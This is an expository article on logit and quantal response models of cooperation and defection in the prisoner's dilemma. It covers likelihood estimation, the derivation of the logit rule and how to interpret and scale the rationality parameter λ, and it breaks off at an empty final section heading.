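# Logit Models of Cooperation and Defection, and How Their Rationality Parameters Are Estimated

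## The prisoner's dilemma and the need for a model with errors

A logit model of cooperation gives the probability that a person will cooperate rather than defect, based on the difference in expected utility between the two actions. The rationality parameter, λ, sets how closely choices follow that difference. At λ = 0 people choose at random, and as λ grows they come closer to always choosing the action with higher expected utility. Economists fit such models to choices in laboratory games and often interpret the estimate of λ as a measure of how noisy those choices are. The accuracy of this interpretation depends on what else the model counts as utility.

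Models of cooperation and defection are usually tested on the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose simultaneously, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R. If both defect, each gets the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Many experimenters also require 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation produces the largest total. The example used from here on has T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which meets both conditions.

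| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play a version of it a hundred times in a row. (The story about prisoners came from the mathematician Albert Tucker.) Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether real players would behave as John Nash's new theory predicted, and the two colleagues did not. Nash replied that a hundred rounds with the same partner are a different game from a single round, because a player can reward or punish what the other did earlier. The cleanest evidence therefore comes from one-shot games, in which two strangers play each other once.

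### What cooperation costs

A player who has to choose without seeing the other's choice needs a guess about it. Call that guess the belief p: the probability the player assigns to the other player cooperating. For now, let utility be simply the player's own payoff. The expected utility of each action is then the average of its two possible payoffs, weighted by the belief:

- Cooperating: pR + (1 − p)S, which is 3p in the example.
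- Defecting: pT + (1 − p)P, which is 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the expected-utility difference, ΔU:

ΔU = p(R − T) + (1 − p)(S − P)

With the example payoffs, this is −2p − (1 − p), or −(1 + p). Cooperating earns 2 points less than defecting against a cooperator (3 instead of 5) and 1 point less against a defector (0 instead of 1). The expected loss from cooperating is therefore 1 point for a player who is sure the other will defect, 1.5 for one who thinks both choices are equally likely, and 2 for one who is sure the other will cooperate.

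With these payoffs, a player loses more by cooperating when the other player is more likely to cooperate, but this isn't true of every prisoner's dilemma. The slope of ΔU in p is R − T − S + P, which can have either sign. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) analyzes two games that economists have run in the laboratory. In one, with T = 12, R = 7, P = 4 and S = 0, ΔU is −(4 + p), so the loss from cooperating again grows with p. In the other, with T = 10, R = 8, P = 3.5 and S = 0, ΔU is −3.5 + 1.5p, so the loss shrinks as p rises.

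In every prisoner's dilemma, ΔU is negative at every belief, because R − T and S − P are both negative and p only determines their weights. Game theorists call defection strictly dominant because it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A selfish player who wants the highest expected payoff can therefore choose to defect without forming a belief about the other player's choice or knowing the other's payoffs.

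Nash equilibrium also predicts mutual defection. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch and get 5 instead of 3. Nor is it an equilibrium for just one player to cooperate, because that player could switch and get 1 instead of 0. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even if players can randomise, because a player will mix two actions only when their expected payoffs are equal, and here defecting always has the higher payoff. Both ideas therefore put the probability of cooperation at zero for every choice of T, R, P and S in the right order, whether cooperating costs a cent or a month's wages.

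### What people do

People cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma even when they are anonymous, play for real money and will never meet again. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used eight games with the same reward (R = 500 units of experimental currency) and different values of T, P and S. University students in Nottingham played all eight without learning any results until the end. In a later experiment, 1,609 online workers played one game each. The table sorts the games by how much a selfish player would expect to lose by cooperating, assuming for illustration that the player believes the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

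| T | P | S | ΔU at p = 0.5 | Students cooperating | Online workers cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 200 | 90 | −105 | 49% | 61% |
| 600 | 200 | 20 | −140 | 45% | 64% |
| 600 | 400 | 180 | −160 | 38% | 47% |
| 800 | 200 | 90 | −205 | 36% | 59% |
| 600 | 400 | 40 | −230 | 33% | 50% |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | −240 | 38% | 53% |
| 800 | 400 | 180 | −260 | 28% | 56% |
| 800 | 400 | 40 | −330 | 28% | 53% |

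Among the students, cooperation falls almost steadily as players give up more by cooperating. The pattern is much less regular among the online workers, perhaps because each of them played only one game and had no other to compare it with. The effect that Gächter and colleagues found in every experiment was that people cooperate more when mutual cooperation pays much better than mutual defection. This fits people who care about the joint outcome, but it also fits selfish people who cooperate by mistake less often when the mistake loses them more. The games with the smaller gain from cooperation also have a higher P, and the design raises S only in proportion, so the gap P − S doubles and a selfish player loses more by cooperating.

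Payoffs mattered in most other experiments too. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) found that cooperation rose from 23% to 60% when they raised only the reward. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports contrary evidence from public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a common pot. It found that people making a single decision may not respond to the size of the benefit. In both kinds of game, cooperation is well above zero.

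### Likelihood, and why zero is a problem

The theory may be acceptable as an approximation, but it is unsuitable for estimation because the standard method, maximum likelihood, fails when a model gives zero probability to an outcome that occurred.

The method is maximum likelihood. Suppose 100 people each play the example game once, and 30 of them cooperate. The simplest model has everyone cooperating with the same unknown probability q, independently of the others. Each cooperator then contributes a factor q to the probability of the data and each defector a factor 1 − q, so the whole record of choices has probability

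L(q) = q³⁰ (1 − q)⁷⁰

The likelihood is the probability of the observed choices as a function of q, with the data held fixed. It is not the probability that a given q is the true one. The maximum likelihood estimate is the q that makes the observed choices most probable. A product of a hundred small numbers is awkward to work with, so statisticians use its logarithm, 30 log q + 70 log(1 − q), which peaks at the same q. Setting its slope to zero gives 30/q = 70/(1 − q), so q = 0.3, which is the observed share, as it should be in a model this simple.

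| Cooperation probability q | Log-likelihood of 30 cooperators in 100 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −69.3 |
| 0.3 | −61.1 |
| 0.1 | −76.5 |
| 0.01 | −138.9 |
| 0 | −∞ |

Differences in this column are logarithms of probability ratios. The first two rows differ by 8.2, so the data are about 3,700 times as probable under q = 0.3 as under coin-tossing.

The bottom row shows the selfish, error-free player described earlier. With q = 0, the likelihood is 0³⁰ × 1⁷⁰, which is zero. It would still be zero if only one player in a million cooperated, so the likelihood can't distinguish a model that is almost always right from one that is always wrong. Adjusting the payoffs or beliefs doesn't help, because ΔU stays negative and the predicted probability of cooperation stays at zero. The likelihood therefore has no peak, and the model's parameters can't be estimated from it. Bland points out in *Computing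 Quantal Response Equilibrium* that a single choice contradicting a deterministic model makes the likelihood zero everywhere, and that games with a strictly dominated action are especially prone to this problem.

The same problem can arise unintentionally when a model is fitted to data. Healy and Park studied methods that choose between models by fitting them to part of a person's choices and testing them on the rest. A flexible model sometimes fits the first part perfectly, so its estimated error rate is zero. A single choice in the second part that the model didn't predict then makes the log-likelihood minus infinity. In their simulations, this could rule out the model that had generated the data.

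The percentage of correct predictions is a more lenient score, but it would be useless for estimating a parameter that measures how often people depart from the better action. "Always defect" would score 70% in the example, and so would every model with q below one half, because defection is the likelier choice for everyone in each of them. Models with q = 0.3 and q = 0.01 would therefore get the same score.

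Models that give every action some positive probability avoid this problem. The crudest version adds a tremble, an error that people make with a fixed probability regardless of how much payoff they lose by it. A tremble of 0.3 would fit the 100 players well, but it would also predict the same 30% in all eight of the Nottingham games, where the students ranged from 28% to 49%. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, instead made the probability of each action depend on its expected utility relative to the alternatives, and fitted the model to experimental data by maximum likelihood. Bland and Turocy (2024) note in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that any finite value of λ in the logit version gives every action a positive probability.

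### Error or kindness?

Calling cooperation an error lets us model it statistically, but doesn't explain why people cooperate. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) make this point in *Private costs and public benefits*, about public goods games in which a selfish player should give nothing. Any contribution in these games counts as an error, but the error may be the player's or that of the researcher who assumed the wrong preferences. Someone who cooperates because they value the other player's payoff has made no mistake.

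These games make confusion hard to tell apart from kindness. When the predicted contribution is zero, a confused player can err only by giving too much, which looks like generosity. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to separate the two by removing the reasons to be kind. Players in groups of five each had 60 tokens a round. A token was worth one cent to a player who kept it, or half a cent to every member of the group if the player contributed it. In the ordinary version, players contributed 44% of their tokens over ten rounds. When Andreoni instead paid them by their rank within the group, so that helping others meant falling behind them, contributions dropped to 13%. A third version showed players their ranks but paid them in the ordinary way, to isolate the effect of knowing their rank.

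Andreoni compared how many people gave something in each version and classed 43% of cooperative moves as kindness, 33% as confusion, and 23% as possibly either. Confusion accounted for 81% of cooperative moves in the first round and 14% in the last. These shares depend on the assumption that payment by rank removes kindness and adds no confusion of its own. Andreoni thought that if this assumption was wrong, the method would overstate confusion, which would make 43% a conservative estimate for kindness.

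Later work has not settled the question. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996), in *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, attributed the excess contributions to random variation and a few altruistic players. More recently, a team led by Wang reported that only 2.5% to 4% of their participants misunderstood a public goods game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that 74% of participants in one of that team's experiments got a different comprehension question wrong after passing a quiz on the rules.

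More data of the same kind would not show whether the cooperators were confused or altruistic. Perhaps 60 of the 100 players did not understand the game and tossed a coin, while the other 40 understood it and defected. Or perhaps nobody was confused, and 30 cared enough about the other player to prefer cooperating. Under both explanations a player drawn at random cooperates with probability 0.3, so both have the same log-likelihood of −61.1, and they would still fit equally well if a million people each played the game once. Changing the payoffs would separate altruists from coin-tossers, because only the altruists would respond. But people may also make mistakes more often when they lose less by them, and then errors would respond to payoffs too.

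## From utility differences to choice probabilities

The logit choice rule makes mistakes rarer as they become more expensive. Suppose a player can choose among several actions, and action i has expected utility Uᵢ. The rule gives action i the probability

Pᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λUⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the available actions. Exponentials are positive, so no action ever has probability zero, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. When the only actions are cooperating and defecting, dividing top and bottom by exp(λU_C) leaves

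P(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λΔU))

Only differences in utility matter. Adding a constant k to every Uᵢ multiplies every exponential by exp(λk), which cancels. A selfish player who gets 10 points just for turning up should therefore cooperate exactly as often as one who doesn't. The odds of cooperating, meaning its probability divided by that of defecting, are exp(λΔU), and taking logarithms gives

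log-odds = λΔU

This is a straight line through zero with slope λ.

In the example game, ΔU is −1.5 for a player with belief p = 0.5. With λ = 1 (an arbitrary value, since the size of λ depends on the units of payoff), the player cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^1.5), or about 18%. The probability is 27% for a player who is sure the other will defect and 12% for one who is sure the other will cooperate. Quantal response equilibrium also requires players' beliefs to be correct.

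Each further point lost divides the odds of cooperation by e, about 2.7, but how far the probability falls depends on where it starts. Losing one point instead of none lowers the probability of cooperation from 50% to 27%, while losing five instead of four lowers it only from 1.8% to 0.7%.

Because ΔU is negative for selfish players, the selfish logit model can't predict a cooperation rate above 50% at any λ. It therefore can't reproduce the results of two of the eight games that Gächter and colleagues ran online, in which more than 60% of the workers cooperated.

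### Unobserved influences on utility

Economists usually derive the formula from influences on choice that the researcher can't see. Suppose a person's total utility from action i is Uᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ covers every influence the researcher hasn't measured, and the person picks the action with the highest total. This is the random utility model that Daniel McFadden developed for choices such as whether to drive or take the bus. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), McFadden treated each individual's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to the researcher's lack of information, whereas psychologists had regarded choice itself as random.

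The logit rule follows if the errors are independent and all have the extreme-value (or Gumbel) distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that such an error falls below x is F(x) = exp(−e^(−λx)). The derivation for two actions takes four steps:

1. The person cooperates if U_C + ε_C exceeds U_D + ε_D, or in other words if ε_D < ε_C + ΔU.
2. Fix ε_C at some value x. The probability of cooperating is then F(x + ΔU), which equals exp(−e^(−λx) e^(−λΔU)).
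3. Average this over all values of x, using the density of ε_C, which is λe^(−λx) exp(−e^(−λx)). The result is ∫ λe^(−λx) exp(−e^(−λx)(1 + e^(−λΔU))) dx, over the whole real line.
4. Substitute t = e^(−λx). The integral becomes ∫ exp(−t(1 + e^(−λΔU))) dt from zero to infinity, which is 1/(1 + e^(−λΔU)).

Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* extends the derivation to many actions by using the fact that the largest of several independent extreme-value utilities also has an extreme-value distribution with the same λ. Choosing action i then reduces to a comparison between i and the best of the other actions. The variance of each error is π²/(6λ²), so a larger λ means smaller errors.

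If the errors are independent and identically distributed, this is the only distribution that gives the logit rule for choice sets of every size. But Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, see no clear economic or psychological reason for errors to follow it. Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2018), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, say that researchers assume it because it makes the algebra convenient.

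### Luce's axiom and the two buses

The psychologist Duncan Luce arrived at almost the same formula in 1959 without mentioning errors. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Let v(x) be the odds of x against any reference action r. The axiom keeps these odds fixed in every set of actions, so the odds of x against y are v(x)/v(y). Since the probabilities add up to one, the probability of x is v(x) divided by the sum of v over all available actions, which is Luce's ratio rule.

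To get a logit model of payoffs, we also need to assume that the odds depend only on the difference in utility, because so far v could depend on payoffs in any way. Let g(d) be the odds when the difference is d. The odds of x against z are the odds of x against y times the odds of y against z, so g(a + b) = g(a)g(b), where a is the difference between x and y and b is the difference between y and z. The only continuous functions that turn sums into products are exponentials, so g(d) = exp(λd). *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) similarly strengthens Luce's axiom so that adding a constant to every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

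In *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit*, Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2023) derive the exponential from a different assumption, that people make unrelated decisions independently. Suppose someone choosing between 0 and 1 point takes the point two times in three. Two such choices, made independently, produce both points with probability 4/9 and neither with probability 1/9. A one-point difference therefore gives odds of 2 to 1, and a two-point difference gives odds of 4 to 1. They prove that any choice rule that always treats unrelated decisions as independent, favors better outcomes and responds smoothly to payoffs must be logit.

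In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu raised a well-known counterexample to independence of irrelevant alternatives. A traveler is indifferent between a train and a red bus and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its color. Under the logit rule, the odds of train against red bus must stay at 1 to 1, and the two buses are equally good, so each of the three options gets a probability of 1/3. But a bus that differs only in color gives the traveler no reason to take the train less often, so the sensible prediction is 1/2 for the train and 1/4 for each bus.

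The same thing would happen in the example game if the experimenter put two identical "defect" buttons on the screen. With λ = 1 and p = 0.5, the predicted rate of cooperation would fall from 18% to 10%. An ordinary prisoner's dilemma has only two actions, so the problem doesn't come up. It is more serious in public goods games, where contributing 10 tokens is a close substitute for contributing 11.

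In the random utility model, the problem comes from assuming that the errors are independent, when whatever makes someone dislike the red bus today will make them dislike the blue one too. Nested logit allows similar options to have correlated errors. In EPFL's lecture slides *Nested logit models*, which use a car instead of the train, the probabilities approach 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus as the buses become perfect substitutes. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, allowed for correlation by using normally distributed errors instead.

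### Precision at a price

The logit rule is also the solution to an optimisation problem. Suppose the player chooses the probabilities themselves, and values both expected utility and randomness. Entropy, H = −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ, is a standard measure of randomness. It is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The player maximises

Σ PᵢUᵢ + (1/λ)H

subject to the probabilities adding up to one. With a multiplier μ for that constraint, the Lagrangian is

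ℒ = Σ PᵢUᵢ − (1/λ) Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ − μ(Σ Pᵢ − 1)

Setting its derivative with respect to Pᵢ to zero gives Uᵢ − (1/λ)(log Pᵢ + 1) − μ = 0, so log Pᵢ = λUᵢ − λμ − 1. The last two terms are the same for every action, so Pᵢ is proportional to exp(λUᵢ). This is the only maximum because the objective is strictly concave.

The entropy term can be interpreted as reflecting the effort that precision takes, without assuming that anyone values randomness. Under this interpretation, the shortfall of entropy below its maximum, divided by λ, is a control cost, which represents the effort of choosing less randomly than a coin toss. Subtracting this cost from expected utility leads to the same choice as adding the entropy term, because the two objectives differ only by a constant. The table shows the trade-off in the example game, again with λ = 1 and p = 0.5.

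| Probability of cooperating | Expected points | Control cost | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 2.31 |
| 0.18 | 2.73 | 0.22 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |

Never cooperating would earn another 0.27 points, but the extra control would cost 0.48.

Wolpert and colleagues instead derive logit from the analyst's limited information. If we know only a player's average payoff, the prediction that assumes the least is the highest-entropy distribution that yields this average, which is again logit. Bland and Turocy describe λ in this setting as a shadow price, the amount of entropy a player must give up, at the margin, to gain one more unit of payoff.

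Matějka and McKay study a person who doesn't know the payoffs but can pay to learn about them, a situation economists call rational inattention. The cost is proportional to how much the person expects the information to reduce the entropy of their beliefs, which corresponds roughly to the number of yes-or-no questions they would have to ask. (Their λ is the cost per unit of information, and therefore the inverse of the λ used here.) The best strategy leads to the choice probabilities

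Pᵢ = Pᵢ⁰ exp(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ Pⱼ⁰ exp(λUⱼ)

where Uᵢ is now the true payoff and Pᵢ⁰ is the probability of choosing action i before learning anything. These weights are part of the solution and depend on what the person believed beforehand. If the actions all looked alike at the start, the weights are equal and cancel, leaving the ordinary logit rule. Otherwise the log-odds of cooperating become λΔU + log(P_C⁰/P_D⁰), and a researcher could easily mistake the second term for a liking for cooperation.

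Rational inattention avoids the bus problem, because someone who knows that two options are duplicates treats them as one. But it fits the prisoner's dilemma less well than control costs do. Matějka and McKay show that a rationally inattentive person never picks an action that is worse than another in every state they consider possible. A selfish player who understands the payoff table knows that cooperating always pays less than defecting, and so would never cooperate. Inattention can explain cooperation only among players who haven't worked out which action pays more. A player with control costs may know that defecting pays more and still cooperate by mistake. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) joins the two ideas in one formula, whose weights combine a fixed reference distribution, as in control-cost models, with the person's own average behavior.

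### Other rules for noisy choice

Several other models turn payoffs into probabilities, and they are easiest to tell apart by varying how many points a player loses by making a mistake. In two more prisoner's dilemmas, cooperating earns less than defecting by a fixed amount, whatever the other player does. The difference is 0.2 points in the first game (T = 3.2, R = 3, P = 0.2, S = 0) and 5 points in the second (T = 13, R = 8, P = 5, S = 0). The table compares four rules at p = 0.5.

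| | Cheap (ΔU = −0.2) | Example (ΔU = −1.5) | Costly (ΔU = −5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit, λ = 1 | 45% | 18% | 0.7% |
| Probit | 45% | 17% | 0.1% |
| Tremble | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Ratio rule on raw payoffs | 47% | 33% | 31% |

Probit is the random utility model with normal errors, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. The probit row uses errors whose spread gives the same slope as logit at ΔU = 0. The two models then give nearly the same probabilities for small and moderate losses. They differ noticeably only at large losses, where the normal distribution has thinner tails, and detecting the difference takes a lot of data on rare choices.

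The tremble probability is set to match logit in the example game. In other games, it predicts too few mistakes when they hardly matter and far too many when they greatly reduce a player's payoff, at least if people notice what they stand to lose.

The ratio rule divides each action's expected payoff by the total, so cooperating in the example game has probability 1.5/(1.5 + 3). The rule satisfies Luce's axiom but doesn't depend only on payoff differences. Adding 10 points to every payoff leaves those differences unchanged but raises the predicted rate of cooperation from 33% to 47%. The rule can also produce probabilities below 0 or above 1 when payoffs are negative, and it gives cooperation a probability of zero if the player is sure the other will defect.

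Models with random preference coefficients attribute variation in choices to differences in what people want. Suppose each player adds the other's payoff, multiplied by a personal weight α, to their own. At p = 0.5 in the example game, cooperating lowers the player's own expected payoff by 1.5 points and raises the other's by 3.5, so players with α above 0.43 always cooperate and the rest never do. If 18% of people are above this threshold, the model predicts the same cooperation rate as logit. Doubling every payoff leaves the threshold and the predicted share of cooperators unchanged, but lowers the logit prediction to 5% because the loss grows relative to the noise.

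Researchers often combine the two, letting coefficients differ between people and adding logit errors. The resulting random coefficients logit model generally doesn't behave like a logit model with average coefficients. Suppose half the players have λ = 0 and half have λ = 2. Then 27% of all players cooperate when the loss is 1.5 points, and 25% when it is 3. Someone fitting a single λ would get 0.65 from the first game and 0.36 from the second, even though no player's λ has changed. As Sandomirskiy and colleagues note, a mixture of different logit rules can never be a logit rule.

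Breitmoser (2012), in *Modeling choice and estimating utility in simple experimental games*, compared models that put the noise in different places, using existing data from dictator games, in which one person decides how much to give to a passive partner, and from the public goods games of Goeree, Holt and Laury. Models with a randomly varying taste for altruism did well on the dictator games but failed on the public goods games. Models that add noise after the person has settled on the best action, close relatives of the tremble, fitted the public goods data well, but their estimates of people's motives in the dictator games weren't robust. Ordinary logit fitted both rather poorly but identified similar motives across treatments. A relative of logit in which neighboring amounts have correlated errors performed best. These results give some support for tying noise to utility, but they also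 suggest that the simple logit formula can have the wrong shape when there are dozens of options.

### What the formula leaves open

The logit formula can't by itself separate slips from unmeasured reasons to cooperate. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) pointed out that one person who draws a new utility function for each choice is formally equivalent to a population of people whose utility functions differ but stay fixed.

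Repeated choices can help distinguish mistakes from tastes. Suppose 18% of people cooperate in the example game. If the same people play it twice, with new partners and no feedback, about 3% would cooperate both times if cooperating were an independent mistake, and 18% would if it reflected fixed tastes. The evidence would still be ambiguous, because some people may be more careless than others, which would also raise the share who cooperate both times.

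In any random utility model, adding an option cannot make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Matějka and McKay construct a case where inattention makes this possible. A risky new option makes it worthwhile to investigate the situation, and the person then sometimes discovers that an action they had been ignoring is the best one. Detecting this effect requires an experimenter to vary the options or what people know beforehand, and a single prisoner's dilemma varies neither.

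People may have hidden tastes and limited attention at once. Kristensen and Zhu (2026) combine the two in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* and ask what choice data could reveal. With enough variation in the observed circumstances, a researcher can recover the systematic parts of payoffs and information costs without knowing what people believed beforehand. The researcher can also recover those prior beliefs if people don't differ in unobserved ways. If they do, the researcher has to assume that the beliefs were not too far from the truth.

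## What the rationality parameter measures

The rationality parameter λ runs from 0, where choice is random, towards infinity, where the player always takes the better action. If two actions are equally good, each has a probability of one half at every finite λ. The table shows what happens in between in the example game, for a selfish player with p = 0.5 who expects to lose 1.5 points by cooperating.

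| λ (per point) | Probability of cooperating |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 32% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.06% |

λ also determines how much choices respond to a small change in payoffs. Differentiating the logit rule with respect to ΔU gives a slope of λP(1 − P), where P is the probability of cooperating. The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, where it equals 1/4, so the slope never exceeds λ/4. With λ = 1, making cooperation 0.1 points cheaper raises the probability of cooperation by at most 2.5 percentage points. In the example game, where P is 18%, the increase is about 1.5 percentage points.

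The quantity 1/λ is often easier to think about than λ because it is measured in units of payoff. When one action is better than the other by 1/λ, the player takes the better action with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. An advantage twice as large gives 88%, and one three times as large gives 95%. If payoffs are in cents and λ = 0.1, about three in four people choose the better action when its advantage is ten cents.

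Physicists use the same formula for the probability that a system is in a state with a given energy. They divide the energy by the temperature, so a hot system is almost equally likely to be in any state and a cold one is nearly always in its lowest-energy state. In the logit rule, 1/λ takes the place of temperature, so some researchers call λ the inverse temperature. Others use the temperature itself, μ, as their parameter and write exp(U/μ) instead of exp(λU). An estimate of 0.5 can therefore mean λ = 0.5 in one paper and λ = 2 in another, and a higher number can mean either more noise or less. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, calls λ the precision parameter and 1/λ the noise parameter.

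### Payoff units

The exponent λΔU has to be a pure number, so λ has units of one over payoff. If λ = 2 with payoffs in euros, an advantage of one euro makes the exponent 2 and the probability of choosing the better action 88%. If we write the same payoffs in cents, the advantage becomes 100, so λ has to be 0.02 to describe the same behavior.

Bland and Turocy prove for games in general that if we multiply every payoff by a positive number K and add a constant, the logit model can produce exactly the same patterns of play, with each λ divided by K.

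Estimates from different games are therefore not comparable until someone puts the payoffs on a common scale, and the choice of scale can change the answer. Suppose one laboratory uses the example game (T = 5, R = 3) and estimates λ = 1, while another uses the previous section's game with a smaller temptation payoff (T = 3.2, R = 3) and estimates λ = 1.2. Multiplying each λ by the range of payoffs, T − S, gives 5 for the first laboratory and 3.8 for the second, so the first laboratory's subjects look more precise. Multiplying by the reward R instead gives 3 and 3.6, which reverses the order. Reporting the predicted choice probabilities for stated payoffs is safer because probabilities have no units.

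### Consistency with an assumed utility function

Researchers often describe λ as a measure of rationality. Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, writes that it "determines the rationality of the player". But in a single prisoner's dilemma with selfish utility and a fixed belief, λ adds no information to the cooperation rate. Rearranging the logit rule gives λ = log-odds/ΔU. If 30 of 100 players cooperate in the example game, the log-odds of cooperating are −0.85, and dividing by ΔU = −1.5 gives λ = 0.56. If 45 cooperate, λ is 0.13, so the more cooperative group is classed as less rational because the model assumes selfish utility.

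A player who values the other's payoff as much as their own gives it a weight of 1. That is well above the 0.43 needed to prefer cooperating in the example game at p = 0.5, so if the player never makes a mistake, they always cooperate. If a researcher fits the selfish logit model to these choices and rules out negative values of λ, the best-fitting λ is zero, the same as for someone tossing a coin. λ measures how consistently people follow the utility function the researcher assumed, so it can be low because that function is wrong.

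A group can look noisy even if each of its members is perfectly consistent. Imagine 100 people who each cooperate if it loses them fewer points than some fixed limit, and defect if it loses them more. The limit is above half a point for 38 of them, above one point for 27, above two for 12 and above three for 5. Half of the 100 defect even when cooperating loses them nothing. These numbers lie on a logit curve with λ = 1, and a researcher who knows only the cooperation rate at each loss would find that the model fits almost perfectly. But here 1/λ measures how much the limits vary from person to person. If the limits were twice as spread out, λ would fall to 0.5, even though everyone would be just as consistent.

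Some of the randomness in real choices is variation in what the same person chooses. Wilcox notes that in experiments on risky choice, people often choose differently when they face the same pair of lotteries again a few minutes later, with no change in their wealth or circumstances. This could be noise in how they evaluate the lotteries, or the influence of something the researcher hasn't measured.

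According to Goeree and colleagues, economists more commonly take the second view, which was also McFadden's. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, call it the purer interpretation of quantal response equilibrium. On this view, λ depends on how much the researcher has left out of the model. If the researcher measured another influence on choice and added it, the estimate of λ would rise even though the players were no more rational.

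Comparing λ between people can be misleading even when they face the same choices. Wilcox estimated λ and a coefficient of risk aversion, ρ, separately for each of 53 people who had made 500 choices between lotteries, using a standard utility function for money, u(z) = z^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ). A higher ρ makes the curve flatter at the amounts in the experiment, so differences in utility are numerically smaller and λ must be larger to produce the same choices. The logarithm of λ rose almost linearly with ρ, with a slope of 4.24, so someone with ρ = 0.9 would typically have a λ about eight times as large as someone with ρ = 0.4. But both would respond about equally to an extra pound when the amounts are around £69, so most of the eightfold difference comes from the units in which the model expresses utility.

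### Higher stakes

Rewriting euros as cents shouldn't affect anyone's choices, but if λ is a fixed trait, raising the actual stakes should. If we multiply all the payoffs in the example game by four, a player with λ = 1 and p = 0.5 should cooperate 0.2% of the time instead of 18%.

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, tested whether larger payoffs change behavior as the logit model predicts, using asymmetric games with two actions per player in which the only Nash equilibrium requires both players to randomise. Larger payoffs can leave that equilibrium unchanged, so Nash's theory predicts no change in behavior, while the logit model with a constant λ predicts a systematic change. They found little support for the logit prediction, which suggests that λ changes with the stakes.

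In *Incentive Magnitude Effects in Experimental Games*, Pulford, Colman and Loomes (2018) compared choices in twelve games with three or four actions per player, under ordinary incentives and under incentives five times as large. If λ is constant, choices should differ greatly between the two. For example, if beliefs stay the same, people who choose the better of two actions 73% of the time at ordinary stakes should choose it more than 99% of the time at five times the stakes. Pulford and colleagues concluded that bigger incentives are not necessarily better.

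Very large stakes do seem to affect how people play. Goeree and colleagues cite experiments on the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass it on. A selfish player should take the larger share at the first opportunity. People took it more often when they could win thousands of dollars, but most still didn't take it at the first stage. λ therefore seems to fall as stakes rise, though perhaps not always in exact proportion.

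Wilcox proposes a model in which the fall is exactly proportional. It is called contextual utility, and it divides the difference in utility by the range of utilities that are possible in the choice at hand:

P(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λΔU / (U_max − U_min)))

Here λ is a pure number, so it no longer depends on units. The idea comes from research on perception. In experiments from the 1950s, people who had to identify tones confused the same target tones more often when the whole set covered a wider range. Wilcox's model assumes that people judge payoffs in a similar way, so an advantage of one point is easier to notice when payoffs run from 0 to 5 than when they run from 0 to 100.

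In the example game, the range for a selfish player is T − S = 5, and a contextual λ of 5 gives the same 18% cooperation at p = 0.5 as before. Multiplying all the payoffs by four no longer changes this prediction. In the costly game from the previous section, where cooperating loses 5 points but payoffs run from 0 to 13, the contextual model with λ = 5 predicts 13% cooperation, compared with 0.7% for ordinary logit with λ = 1.

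Wilcox developed the contextual model for a different reason, to ensure that a person with a higher coefficient of risk aversion would always be more likely to choose the safer of two lotteries with the same average payoff. Ordinary logit models with a constant λ do not guarantee this. The contextual model also predicted choices better than its competitors in a well-known set of lottery data. It would explain why McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found so little effect of payoff magnitude, but not why players in the centipede game responded to very large stakes.

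### The same people in different games

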